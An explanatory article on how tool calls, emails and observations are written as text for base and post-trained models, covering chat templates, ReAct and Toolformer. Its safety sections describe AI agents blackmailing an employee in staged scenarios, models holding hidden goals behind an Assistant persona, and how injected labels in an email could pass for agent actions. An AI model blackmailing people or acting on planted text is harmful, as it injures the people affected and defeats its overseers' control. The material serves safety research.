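# Writing tool calls, emails and environment feedback as plain text for base models

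## What does it mean to put an agent's environment into text for a base model?

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes. The model may write a request to search the web or send an email. A program recognises the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Engineers call the request a tool call, the program a harness, and the result an observation.

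Agents normally run on post-trained models, which developers have trained further on conversations, preferences or tasks. A base model has had no such training and only continues documents. To place one in an office or a code repository, someone must first write that setting as a document. The way they write it is called the rendering, which engineers also call serialization. AI safety researchers use renderings to run scenarios in which an agent could deceive or harm someone on both a base model and its post-trained version, to investigate which stage of training the misbehaviour comes from.

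### Next-token prediction before and after post-training

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that average three to four characters in English by the rule of thumb in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software draws one of them, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the single steps:

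P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The prompt conditions every step. A text-only model has no other channel through which news of its present surroundings could arrive.

Pre-training fits these probabilities to a huge body of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses "base model" only for a model that has gone through this phase and no later one. In its example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job. He secretly wants the job himself, and in the completed story he gives her a lukewarm reference. The essay argues that a model has to represent what each character wants and believes to continue such a story well.

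Post-training then adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's responses fit the developers' preferences. The dialogue still enters the model as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that causal language models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". A chat template marks the turns within that sequence, with one marker to open the user's turn and another to open the assistant's. Developers choose these markers by convention. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both chat models built on Mistral-7B, but they use different markers, and either performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the harness omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may even continue the user's message instead of answering it.

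Qwen's developers say their "-Base" models have not learned the chat template. A base model can still produce an assistant's answers. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 prompt in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the real one, and the base model continued the pattern. Completed cases used this way are called few-shot examples.

Removing the chat template from a post-trained model does not recover the base model, so a study that needs the base model has to run it directly. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as metadata from a programming notebook, much as a base model might. But Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, then had the model complete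 the user's sentence announcing the result. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over fifty variants of the test, the post-trained model leaned towards the task it prefers when it answers as the assistant, while its base model stayed near even odds.

### The agent loop is text too

Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives the example of a chat model that can call a weather function and receives a question about the temperature in Paris. The harness puts a description of the function into the prompt. The model generates a JSON object (a standard notation for named fields and values) containing the function's name and the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius", then stops. Code outside the model parses the object, runs the function and appends the returned string, "22", to the conversation. The harness calls the model again, and the model generates the reply that it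 is 22°C in Paris.

The function in this tutorial always returns 22, though according to a comment in the code, a real one should look up the temperature. The model would give the same answer if the 22 came from a real lookup, because the string the harness appended is its only information about the temperature in Paris. Researchers rely on the same fact when they present a model with a fictional office.

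OpenAI's guide to the format it used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models shows a full cycle of this kind as one string. The string begins with the system message and tool definitions, followed by the user's question, the model's reasoning, its call, the tool's result and the marker that opens the assistant's next message. One special token closes a tool call and signals the harness to stop generating. The details vary by developer. OpenAI gives tool results their own role, whereas Qwen's template formats them as special user messages. NVIDIA, whose serving software has to extract calls from many models' output, lists separate formats for the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and gpt-oss families, some in JSON and one in Python list syntax.

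A post-trained model's tool call is generated text in an agreed form, and Qwen's *Function Calling* describes the technique as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering". Post-training makes the model reliably generate the right markers and end its turn where the harness expects. This reliability depends on the trained format. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a prompt in the wrong format can cause cascading generation problems and will at the least worsen function calling. A harness can't count on this reliability from a base model, so it has to find the action in ordinary prose or in a homemade notation, such as the ReAct format's alternating thoughts, actions and observations. It also has to halt generation itself when a chosen piece of text, the stop string, appears.

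### Why stage misalignment on a base model?

Much of the evidence that AI systems might scheme against their developers or users comes from staged scenarios, and the usual objection is that the model was playing a part. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, bases this objection on the distinction between capability and propensity. A scenario can show that a model can produce a harmful act, but it is much weaker evidence of how readily the model would do so elsewhere, particularly if the researchers assigned a role, set a goal and made an unethical route the convenient way to reach it. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which an agent learns from company email that an employee is having an affair. Anthropic acknowledges in the study's supplementary materials that the story closed off other ways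 of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The paper compares the model to an actor who kneecaps a rival on stage while playing a gangster, from which the audience learns nothing about what he wants or how he behaves at home. The paper also suggests that much of the apparent danger may come from the cover story, since a model that wavers between "finish the task" and "shut down" sounds dangerous, but nobody would be interested if it wavered in the same way between two desserts.

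Experiments on post-trained models support part of this. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models with prompts that assigned them a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kind of question came without a persona. An assigned character can therefore govern what a model does. But those prompts named the character outright, and the blackmail scenario never tells the agent to be a blackmailer, so the result cannot show that the two cases work the same way.

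A model that is only playing a blackmailer still sends a real email if its mailbox works, so one might argue that the role-playing doesn't matter. Summerfield and colleagues grant that capability alone creates risk, but they rank it well below a propensity to scheme, because people can simply tell a fully compliant model what to do. This seems right for forecasting, since how often the behaviour will occur outside the laboratory depends on whether it comes from the model or from the script, though it is less comforting to the employee being blackmailed.

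They recommend that researchers trace each harmful behaviour to pre-training, fine-tuning or prompting, and they complain that many studies have no sensible baseline. Running the scenario on the base model is one way to act on both points. Nobody has trained the base model to be an assistant, so its rate of blackmail roughly estimates how often a document of this sort continues with blackmail. If the post-trained model blackmails about as often, the script and the pre-training data may be enough to explain the result. A much higher rate suggests that post-training added to the tendency to blackmail, and a much lower rate suggests that post-training suppressed it. Each of these interpretations is open to challenge. For example, a base model may score low only because it drifted away from the scenario and never produced a usable email. But without the base model, researchers can hardly ask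 which stage of training produced the behaviour.

Both stages of training probably leave traces. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pre-training data still differed after post-training in how often they gave misaligned answers. The model with extra pre-training material on well-behaved AI had one of the lowest rates. Further fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, then made all four broadly misaligned.

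The persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues about what post-training changes, would help in interpreting such comparisons. It holds that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the finished system behaves. An experiment by Lu and colleagues gives the theory some support. They took two post-trained models and found the direction in their internal activations that separates the default Assistant from other characters. They then pushed the corresponding base models along that direction while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful human types such as therapists and consultants, so some of the Assistant's traits were present before post-training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete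 the theory is. The network might have goals of its own and merely act out the Assistant, which they picture as an alien creature, the "shoggoth", behind a mask. A crude mechanism might switch between characters in pursuit of an aim that none of them holds, or another character might be playing the Assistant. The model might also be telling a story whose plot requires a helpful assistant to go bad. The view furthest from the shoggoth is what they call the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have aims. They think the present evidence does not decide between these views, and they find it plausible that much heavier post-training will make the theory less useful.

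If the theory is broadly right, the role-play objection is somewhat weaker, because the Assistant's ordinary good conduct is also a role. The question would then be how firmly training holds the model to that role when a scenario offers it another. Lu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant role.

### One email in two renderings

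Take an office agent that handles email for a man named Martin. Ines writes to ask whether they can move a meeting from 14:00 to 15:00, and the agent can send a reply. In a chat template like Qwen's, the text opens with a system turn that states the agent's job and lists one function, send_email, with fields for the recipient and the body. The user's turn contains the email from Ines. After the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model generates this object between a pair of tags:

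```
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "Ines",
               "body": "15:00 is fine. See you then."}}
```

The model then generates the marker that ends its turn. The harness parses the object, sends the email and enters a confirmation in a new turn. Flattened into plain text, the same events might look like this:

```
You are Martin's office assistant. You can reply to his email.
Ines wrote: Could we move today's meeting from 14:00 to 15:00?
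Reply to Ines: 15:00 is fine. See you then.
Reply sent.
```

The harness wrote the first two lines and the last, and the model wrote the third, but the text doesn't show who wrote which line. It also doesn't mark the instruction to the agent differently from the request from Ines. If Ines had included a line beginning "Reply to" in her message, a harness that searched the whole text for that phrase would have mistaken it for the agent's action. The template separates the speakers with control tokens that have their own entries in the model's vocabulary.

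The flat version is also vague about what the agent can do. "You can reply to his email" gives no function name or fields, and a base model could just as well write that the assistant moves the meeting in Martin's calendar, even though no calendar tool exists. The harness finds no valid action in that sentence, which engineers count as a parse failure, but the text continues as though the meeting had moved.

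A post-trained model has learned to generate a marker where its part ends. A base model will probably keep writing after "See you then", because a document like this one probably goes on, and "Reply sent." is a very likely next line. If the model writes that line itself, the transcript contains an invented observation, which reports that an email was sent when no tool sent it. A stop string at the line break after the reply would prevent this, but it would also cut off any reply that runs to a second paragraph.

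## How does a thought-action-observation trace turn a text predictor into an agent?

The flat rendering of Martin's inbox didn't distinguish the agent's words from anyone else's. One remedy is to start each entry with a label: "Thought" for the agent's reasoning, "Action" for a command for the harness to run, and "Observation" for the result. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the first widely used rendering of this kind in *ReAct*. They tested it mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, and did no fine-tuning for their main results. The prompt contained one to six few-shot examples, each showing a complete task.

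### Thoughts as a kind of action

Yao and colleagues begin with the usual description of an agent. At step t the agent has a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

in which each o is an observation and each a is an action. It draws its next action from a probability distribution π(aₜ | cₜ), called its policy. In a text game the possible actions form a set A, with members such as "go to cabinet 1". ReAct enlarges the set to

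Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language. If the agent picks something from A, the environment carries it out and returns an observation. Anything it picks from L is a thought, which leaves the environment as it was and brings no observation. The thought simply joins the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thoughtₜ)

The space of possible thoughts, L, is unlimited, so an agent that knew no language would find it very hard to learn which thoughts are useful. A base model's policy is its next-token distribution, which already gives high probability to sensible sentences. A thought can affect the world only by making some actions more likely, whether the next action or later ones, and it can do this because the model conditions each token on the ones before it.

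One of the paper's worked examples shows how thoughts are meant to guide actions. The question is about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. A Wikipedia search returns a paragraph that doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the next thought is to look that phrase up. The lookup names the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" leads to a page about two different regions, the next thought is to search for the one in the United States, and the article on it gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The researchers wrote these thoughts themselves. For question answering, they put a thought before every action. In longer tasks, they used thoughts sparingly and let the model decide when to write one.

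### The harness loop

The model supplies only part of such a trace. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the code for running the method on GPT-3, in a version that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The loop itself would work with any model that continues text. For Wikipedia questions it goes like this:

1. The harness builds the prompt from a short instruction, six worked examples and the new question, and adds "Thought 1:" at the end.
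2. The model continues the text. Generation halts when the model produces the stop string, a new line beginning with "Observation 1:".
3. The harness splits the new text at "Action 1:" into a thought and an action. If it can't find that label, it keeps the first line as the thought, writes "Action 1:" itself and asks the model for one more line.
4. The harness runs the action, which can search Wikipedia for a title, look up a phrase on the current page or submit a final answer.
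5. The harness appends the thought, the action and the real result to the prompt, with the result after the label "Observation 1:".
6. The harness adds "Thought 2:" and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the model submits an answer. After seven steps without one, the harness submits a blank.

The code for ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, uses a sparser notation. A ">" opens the agent's line, a line break is the stop string, and a thought is a line that starts with "think:". The harness sends the thought to the simulator like any other command, then discards the reply and writes "OK." in its place. So in this version a thought is followed by an observation of sorts, but it doesn't change the household.

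Here is the email from Ines as a trace. The left column shows who writes each line, and the model's input contains only the right column.

```
harness | You are Martin's office assistant. You have two actions:
        | Reply[name: text] and Finish[].
harness | (two worked examples with other emails)
harness | Ines wrote: Could we move today's meeting from 14:00 to 15:00?
harness | Thought 1:
model   |   Ines wants to meet an hour later. I see nothing
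        |   against it, so I will accept.
model   | Action 1: Reply[Ines: 15:00 is fine. See you then.]
harness | Observation 1: Reply sent.
harness | Thought 2:
model   |   Ines has her answer, so the task is done.
model   | Action 2: Finish[]
```

This fixes several faults of the flat version. The reply can run to a second paragraph because generation now stops at "Observation 1:" instead of at a line break. The harness looks for an action only in the text the model has just generated, so it won't treat a line in Ines's email as a command. The list of actions has no calendar entry, and the examples show the exact form of a reply.

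The labels are still ordinary text, however. If Ines typed "Thought 2:" and a sentence of her own into her message, there would be no control token to distinguish her line from the agent's. The stop string also works only if the model writes it exactly. If the model wrote "Result:" instead, it would go on to invent an observation. Yao's code limits each generation to 100 tokens, which is enough for a search command but would cut off many emails.

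Other developers soon copied the arrangement. An early version of the agent library LangChain has a ReAct agent that uses the same three labels. Its harness also writes "Thought:", and its stop string is "Observation:" on a new line, without the number.

### What Yao and colleagues found

The researchers used four tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. In FEVER, the model decides whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the available information. In both tasks, the model has to search for the passages itself. In ALFWorld, the agent moves around and uses household objects, and in WebShop, it searches a simulated store with 1.18 million products for one that fits a customer's request.

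The comparison prompts used the same examples, keeping either only the actions and observations or only the thoughts. Keeping only the thoughts gives chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing but looks nothing up. The table shows PaLM-540B's percentage of correct answers or completed tasks, using the best of six prompts for ALFWorld.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
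|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best mix of ReAct and chain of thought | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| System trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

Thoughts helped most in the interactive tasks. In ALFWorld, even the worst ReAct prompt, with a 48% success rate, beat the best prompt without thoughts. Agents that wrote no thoughts lost track of where things were or failed to break the goal into parts. ReAct's lead over trained systems is less impressive than it looks. ReAct mentions in a footnote that a fine-tuned GPT-2 had done much better than the paper's ALFWorld baseline, but leaves that model out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.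 The prompt also mattered a good deal. ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across six ALFWorld prompts that combined the same few hand-written examples in different ways.

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought. The ReAct paper investigates why through a manual review of 200 transcripts, half from each method, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Other reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Some of ReAct's were loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, and the paper suggests these may have come from always choosing the most likely next token. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. Real observations kept the model closer to the facts, but unhelpful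 ones could disrupt its reasoning.

ReAct's performance also depended on model size. With prompting alone, it was the worst of the four methods on PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Fine-tuning these models on 3,000 successful ReAct traces made it the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. The smaller models could evidently learn the format, but a handful of examples in a prompt was not enough to teach it well.

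Yao and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned GPT-3. It beat PaLM by 78.4% to 70.9% on ALFWorld and by about a point on HotpotQA, and they suggested that its extra training might be the reason. In figures Yao later published with the code, PaLM did better on the other two tasks, scoring 62.2% to GPT-3's 54% on FEVER and 40% to 35.8% on WebShop. The two models came from different companies and were trained on different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of post-training, but they do show that a large base model could keep up with a post-trained one in this format.

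### Do the thoughts or the examples do the work?

A ReAct prompt contains both thoughts and examples, so its success could come from either. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tries to separate their effects. It tests four post-trained models on ALFWorld, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct playing 134 games and the more expensive GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus playing 60. It changes only the worked examples and keeps the test games and harness the same.

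In some versions, they changed the thoughts. They gathered all of an example's thoughts into one long thought at the start, or replaced each with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also reversed the order of sentences within thoughts, and inserted failed actions with or without an explanation. Other changes made the examples less like the test game. In one version, they renamed 36 objects and places, changing "cabinet" to "cupboard", for example. In others, they took one or both examples from a different type of household task, whereas Yao and colleagues had always taken both from the same type as the test game.

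The same three researchers added the actions-only baseline, WebShop and margins of error in a journal version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, which is the source of these ALFWorld success rates in percent:

| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts moved to start | Placebo thoughts | Renamed objects | Both examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
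| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the position and content of the thoughts matter little, and that the models mostly copy from examples that resemble the test. The last column is strong evidence for the copying, because no model completed more than 7% of the games even though the household, the labels and most of the actions stayed the same.

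Their evidence about the thoughts is weaker. With 60 games, a success rate near 40% has a margin of about 12 points either way, so GPT-4's gain from placebo thoughts could be chance. Claude's fall from 56.6% to 30% is too large to dismiss as chance, which suggests that the content of the thoughts did matter for Claude. The ReAct baseline for GPT-3.5-Instruct also rose from 44.7% in the 2024 version to 50.7% in the journal version, while the figures for the altered prompts stayed the same. As a result, inserting failed actions, which scored 47%, went from a small improvement to a small loss. Moving the thoughts to the start still leaves the model with thoughts, in the form of a complete plan before its first action. That may be a better use of them in a household where only the agent changes anything.

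The collapse in the last column may also have happened because the examples left out a command the model needed. Yao's ALFWorld prompt never lists the available commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. For games about putting an object somewhere, Verma and colleagues substituted examples about examining an object under a lamp, which don't use the command for putting things down. The model may have chosen the right action but lacked the wording the simulator accepts. Missing commands can't fully explain the collapse, though. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success still fell from 52% to 9% when the examples placed one object and the game required placing two, even though those examples included every command it needed.

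The WebShop results are mostly inconclusive, because none of the models completed more than about 8% of the purchases under any prompt. GPT-3 had completed 35.8% in Yao's own run. Bhambri and colleagues used a fresh random sample of requests and suggest that it had less in common with the example, but the drop is so large that it is hard to treat the two set-ups as equivalent.

All of this evidence comes from post-trained models. On PaLM, the base model, Yao and colleagues found that both the presence of thoughts and their content made a difference. They tried examples whose thoughts only restated the current goal and subgoal, imitating an earlier robotics method called Inner Monologue. The best prompt of this kind reached 53%, compared with 71% for ordinary ReAct. In one ALFWorld game that the agent had failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another,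 and the agent then succeeded. One edited game is only an illustration, but the thoughts clearly steered the actions in it. Google has since retired PaLM, so nobody can run the placebo test on the model that produced the original result.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies address the dispute mostly through side comparisons made while testing their own agents. *SkillGen* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a post-trained model, in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. The agent had 20 actions per task, with or without a thought before each. Adding thoughts raised the success rate slightly, from 40.2% to 43.4%, and doubled the number of calls to the model.

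In *ReCAP* (2025), the agent splits a task into subtasks and returns to the larger plan after finishing each one. Removing its new "think" reasoning made little difference on a long cooking task. But success fell significantly when the agent returned to the plan and saw only the names of earlier steps, without the reasoning behind them. A written thought may therefore matter less for the next action than for later steps, when the agent needs a record of what it had planned.

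Better thoughts don't necessarily fix the mistake that makes an agent fail. *MetaAct* (2026) compared ReAct in ScienceWorld with a variant that used its thoughts to keep checking its state against its goal. The variant's average partial score rose from 27.5 to 31.9 and it needed fewer steps, but both agents completed only 3 of 60 tasks because they kept making the same irreversible error. When the harness restricted which actions the agent could take, the success rate rose to 30%.

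An agent's actions can also fail to follow from its thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues found that about 40% of the actions GPT-3.5-Instruct took straight after a thought were invalid, compared with around 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes ReAct agents that abandon their stated plans while looking for the cause of a problem, because they forget earlier steps, fail to revise the plan or settle on a cause too soon. In a misalignment scenario that uses this format, a thought that spells out a plan to blackmail someone is therefore weaker evidence about why the model wrote the next action than about the transcript it is producing.

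Newer evidence on examples largely agrees with Verma and colleagues. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) found that a single hand-written example greatly improved a ReAct agent, and that examples chosen for relevance made it succeed more consistently on repeated runs. Examples also helped with tasks involving apps the agent had not seen, so their benefit isn't limited to near copies. *Reflecting with Two Voices* (2025) attributes one agent's failure to two fixed examples whose tasks had a different structure from its own. The agent, which ran on Llama 3.1, had to book a table for two at a top-rated new restaurant in Toronto. Halfway through, it began searching for Malaysian restaurants, which nobody had asked for, and it never confirmed a booking.

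If examples matter this much, they create a dilemma for a researcher staging an office scenario on a base model. Suppose the scenario gives the agent an opportunity to blackmail an employee. An example in which an agent exploits a secret would show the model the behaviour under study. Examples about meeting requests avoid that, but then the opportunity for blackmail resembles nothing in the examples, and the models in Verma and colleagues' experiment nearly stopped functioning in that condition. The researcher can at least use every available command in harmless examples, including the commands that misconduct would require. An agent that has seen how to write to an outside address for an ordinary reason will not fail merely because it doesn't know the format.

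### What a base model can infer from the labels

The labels let a base model infer what kind of document it is continuing. After two or three completed cases with numbered thoughts, actions and observations, the most likely continuation is another such case, in which someone pursues a task step by step and gets results back. The pattern depends little on instructions. Bhambri and colleagues noticed that even their post-trained models wrote no thoughts when the examples contained none.

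The most recent label also indicates whose turn it is. In every earlier example in the prompt, "Thought 3:" is followed by first-person reasoning and then a command in a fixed form, while "Observation 3:" is followed by an encyclopedia paragraph or a message from the simulator. The model can write either part, and the label determines which it is likely to write. The harness therefore adds "Thought 3:" itself, so that the model starts in the agent's role and cannot first begin a new question or comment on the transcript.

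Developers now often use instructions to define a post-trained model's turns. *DeReAct* (2026) still uses the three labels, in a system prompt that stays the same for research questions and software repairs. The prompt lists thinking, acting and observing the result as the agent's tasks at each step, then requires exactly one thought and one action per response. A post-trained model can treat that requirement as a limit on its own turn. For a base model, it is just another sentence in the document, and the earlier list suggests that the agent also writes the observation, so the harness still needs its stop string.

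## How do tool calls placed inside running prose work?

A ReAct trace gives every action its own labelled line. A call can also sit in the middle of a sentence, like an editor's note in square brackets. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to write calls of this kind. One of its outputs reads:

```
Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%)
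passed the test.
```

A calculator supplied the 0.29. If a reader deleted everything between the square brackets, the sentence would still be complete.

In the paper's notation, a call c consists of a tool's name a and an input i. Here is its text form, first without a result and then with a result r:

e(c) = [a(i)]

e(c, r) = [a(i) → r]

The brackets and the arrow are ordinary characters, so the researchers did not have to add anything to the model's vocabulary. They used five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar that returns today's date, and a translator into English.

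Toolformer is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters. The fine-tuning used text containing tool calls that GPT-J had written before this training, so the data preparation, rather than the later test scores, shows how a base model handles the format.

### GPT-J as an annotator

The researchers started from ordinary web pages. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a short instruction and two to five worked examples. One example for the question-answering tool gives a sentence about Joe Biden's birthplace, first in plain form and then with one question inserted before "Scranton" and another before "Pennsylvania". The prompt ends with a new text after the label "Input:" and an empty "Output:" for GPT-J to fill in.

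The software did not wait for GPT-J to start a call. It went through the new text and read off, at each position i, the probability that GPT-J gave to an opening bracket:

pᵢ = P( "[" | prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ )

By default it kept up to five positions where this probability was above 5%. It had GPT-J write up to five calls at each position, discarded any call without a closing bracket, then ran the rest and recorded the results. Good places for the calculator and the translator were rarer, so for those tools it dropped the 5% minimum and tried up to twenty positions with up to ten calls each.

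The prompt contains the whole text, including the part after the position of the call, so GPT-J already has "Scranton" in its input when it writes a question to go before that word. Schick and colleagues note in an appendix that the model can look ahead in this way while annotating but not in later use, which is why they removed translation calls whose input appeared only after the call. In this step, GPT-J continues the work of someone marking up a finished text rather than that of a writer looking up a missing fact.

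### The filter

Many of the candidate calls were useless. For a sentence about 85 patients (23%), GPT-J wrote a calculator call that divided 85 by 23. For a sentence beginning "The last time I was with him", it wrote a call to the question-answering system with the question "Who was last time I was with?", and the system returned "The Last Time".

To remove such calls, the researchers checked whether the result helped GPT-J to predict the next words of the original text. They measured this with a weighted loss, which is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability:

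Lᵢ(z) = − Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log P(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

Here z is some text placed in front of the document, and the weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call's position to 1/15 for the fifth. Every later token has a weight of zero. The filter compares two values of this loss, with ε standing for an empty string:

Lᵢ⁺ = Lᵢ( e(c, r) )

Lᵢ⁻ = min( Lᵢ(ε), Lᵢ( e(c, ε) ) )

The first is the loss when GPT-J has the call and its result. The second is the loss with no call or with a call that received no result, whichever is lower. A call survives if

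Lᵢ⁻ − Lᵢ⁺ ≥ τ

with the threshold τ normally set to 1.0, and to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. The weights add up to one, so with natural logarithms a drop of 1.0 means that the typical probability of the next few tokens (their weighted geometric mean) rose by a factor of about 2.7.

The minimum is there because a question can reveal its own answer. If GPT-J asked "Is Pittsburgh called the Steel City?", the words "Steel City" would become easier to predict even if no answer came back. The loss without a result would already be low, so the call would fail unless the answer lowered the loss much further.

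Schick and colleagues illustrate the filter with the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City" and two candidate questions, one about the city's other name and one about its country. They give no numbers for this example, so the losses in this table are invented. The table treats each word as one token and assumes that the next sentence begins with "It".

| Text in front of the document | the | Steel | City | . | It | Weighted loss |
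|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.84 |
| Other name? (no result) | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.66 |
| Other name? → Steel City | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| Which country? (no result) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.84 |
| Which country? → United States | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.76 |

For the question about the other name, L⁻ is 1.66 and L⁺ is 0.52. The difference of 1.14 is above the threshold, so the filter keeps the call. The question about the country lowers the loss by only 0.08, so the filter removes that call.

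The real scores mostly match common sense. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gives that length, scored 2.08, and a call dividing 85 by 23 scored −0.02. But the filter measures how much a call helps with prediction, which is not quite the same as relevance. On a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", a search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a 1971 rock single but still scored 0.92, just short of the usual threshold.

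When scoring the calls, the researchers put each one in front of the whole document, although it belonged in the middle of a sentence. They explain in a footnote that GPT-J had not yet trained on text containing calls, so a call in mid-sentence would have interrupted the flow, looked unlike its pre-training text and made its predictions worse. They do not report measuring this effect. If they are right, each inline call in a scenario would make a base model's predictions worse, though a few worked examples at the start should reduce the effect.

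### Pausing at the arrow

The researchers then inserted the surviving calls and their results into the texts at the chosen positions and fine-tuned GPT-J on up to 25,000 examples per tool, using the ordinary next-token objective. The texts were otherwise unchanged. With calls switched off, the new model predicted ordinary text as well as a copy of GPT-J trained on the same texts without calls.

The fine-tuned model generates text normally until it produces the arrow. The harness then stops it, runs the call, and adds the result and the closing bracket, and the model continues the sentence. The arrow is a stop string, like "Observation 1:" in ReAct. If the harness didn't stop the model there, the model would presumably write its own result, since its training text always had one after the arrow.

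The table gives some of the scores in percent. T-REx consists of factual statements missing their last word or words, ASDiv of arithmetic word problems, and TriviaQA of general knowledge questions. The researchers wrote DATESET, which consists of questions about dates. OPT and this version of GPT-3 are larger base models without tools.

| Model | T-REx | ASDiv | TriviaQA | DATESET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
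| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 43.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without calls | 33.2 | 9.6 | 45.6 | 2.9 |
| Toolformer, calls switched off | 34.9 | 14.8 | 46.7 | 5.9 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 40.4 | 48.8 | 27.3 |
| OPT (66 billion parameters) | 30.1 | 6.0 | 45.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 39.8 | 14.0 | 65.9 | 0.8 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, at completing facts and doing sums, which was striking in 2023. Its DATESET result is less surprising, because the questions depend on the current date and only Toolformer could look it up. On TriviaQA it stayed far behind GPT-3, and Schick and colleagues attribute this to a crude search engine and to the model's inability to try a second query.

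Toolformer says that its model "independently decides" to consult the question-answering tool on 98.1% of the fact-completion items. That figure depended heavily on the decoding settings. The harness opened a call whenever the bracket that starts one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if the model preferred another word. When the bracket had to be the single most likely token, the model made calls on 40.3% of T-REx items and on 8.5% of questions in another set, WebQS. It also seemed to choose sensibly under that rule, since the T-REx items it answered without a call were easier for it than average. If the harness in a misalignment scenario opened an email call whenever the bracket reached the top ten, the number of threatening emails would depend on that setting as well as on the model, which would be a serious confound.

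The benefit also depended on model size. The researchers repeated the procedure with three of the tools on four GPT-2 models, and found that models below about 775 million parameters did no better with tools than without them. The Wikipedia search was an exception, perhaps because it is easy to use. Schick and colleagues also found that the Wikipedia search, a weak tool, no longer helped LLaMA 7B, which is about the same size as GPT-J but stronger.

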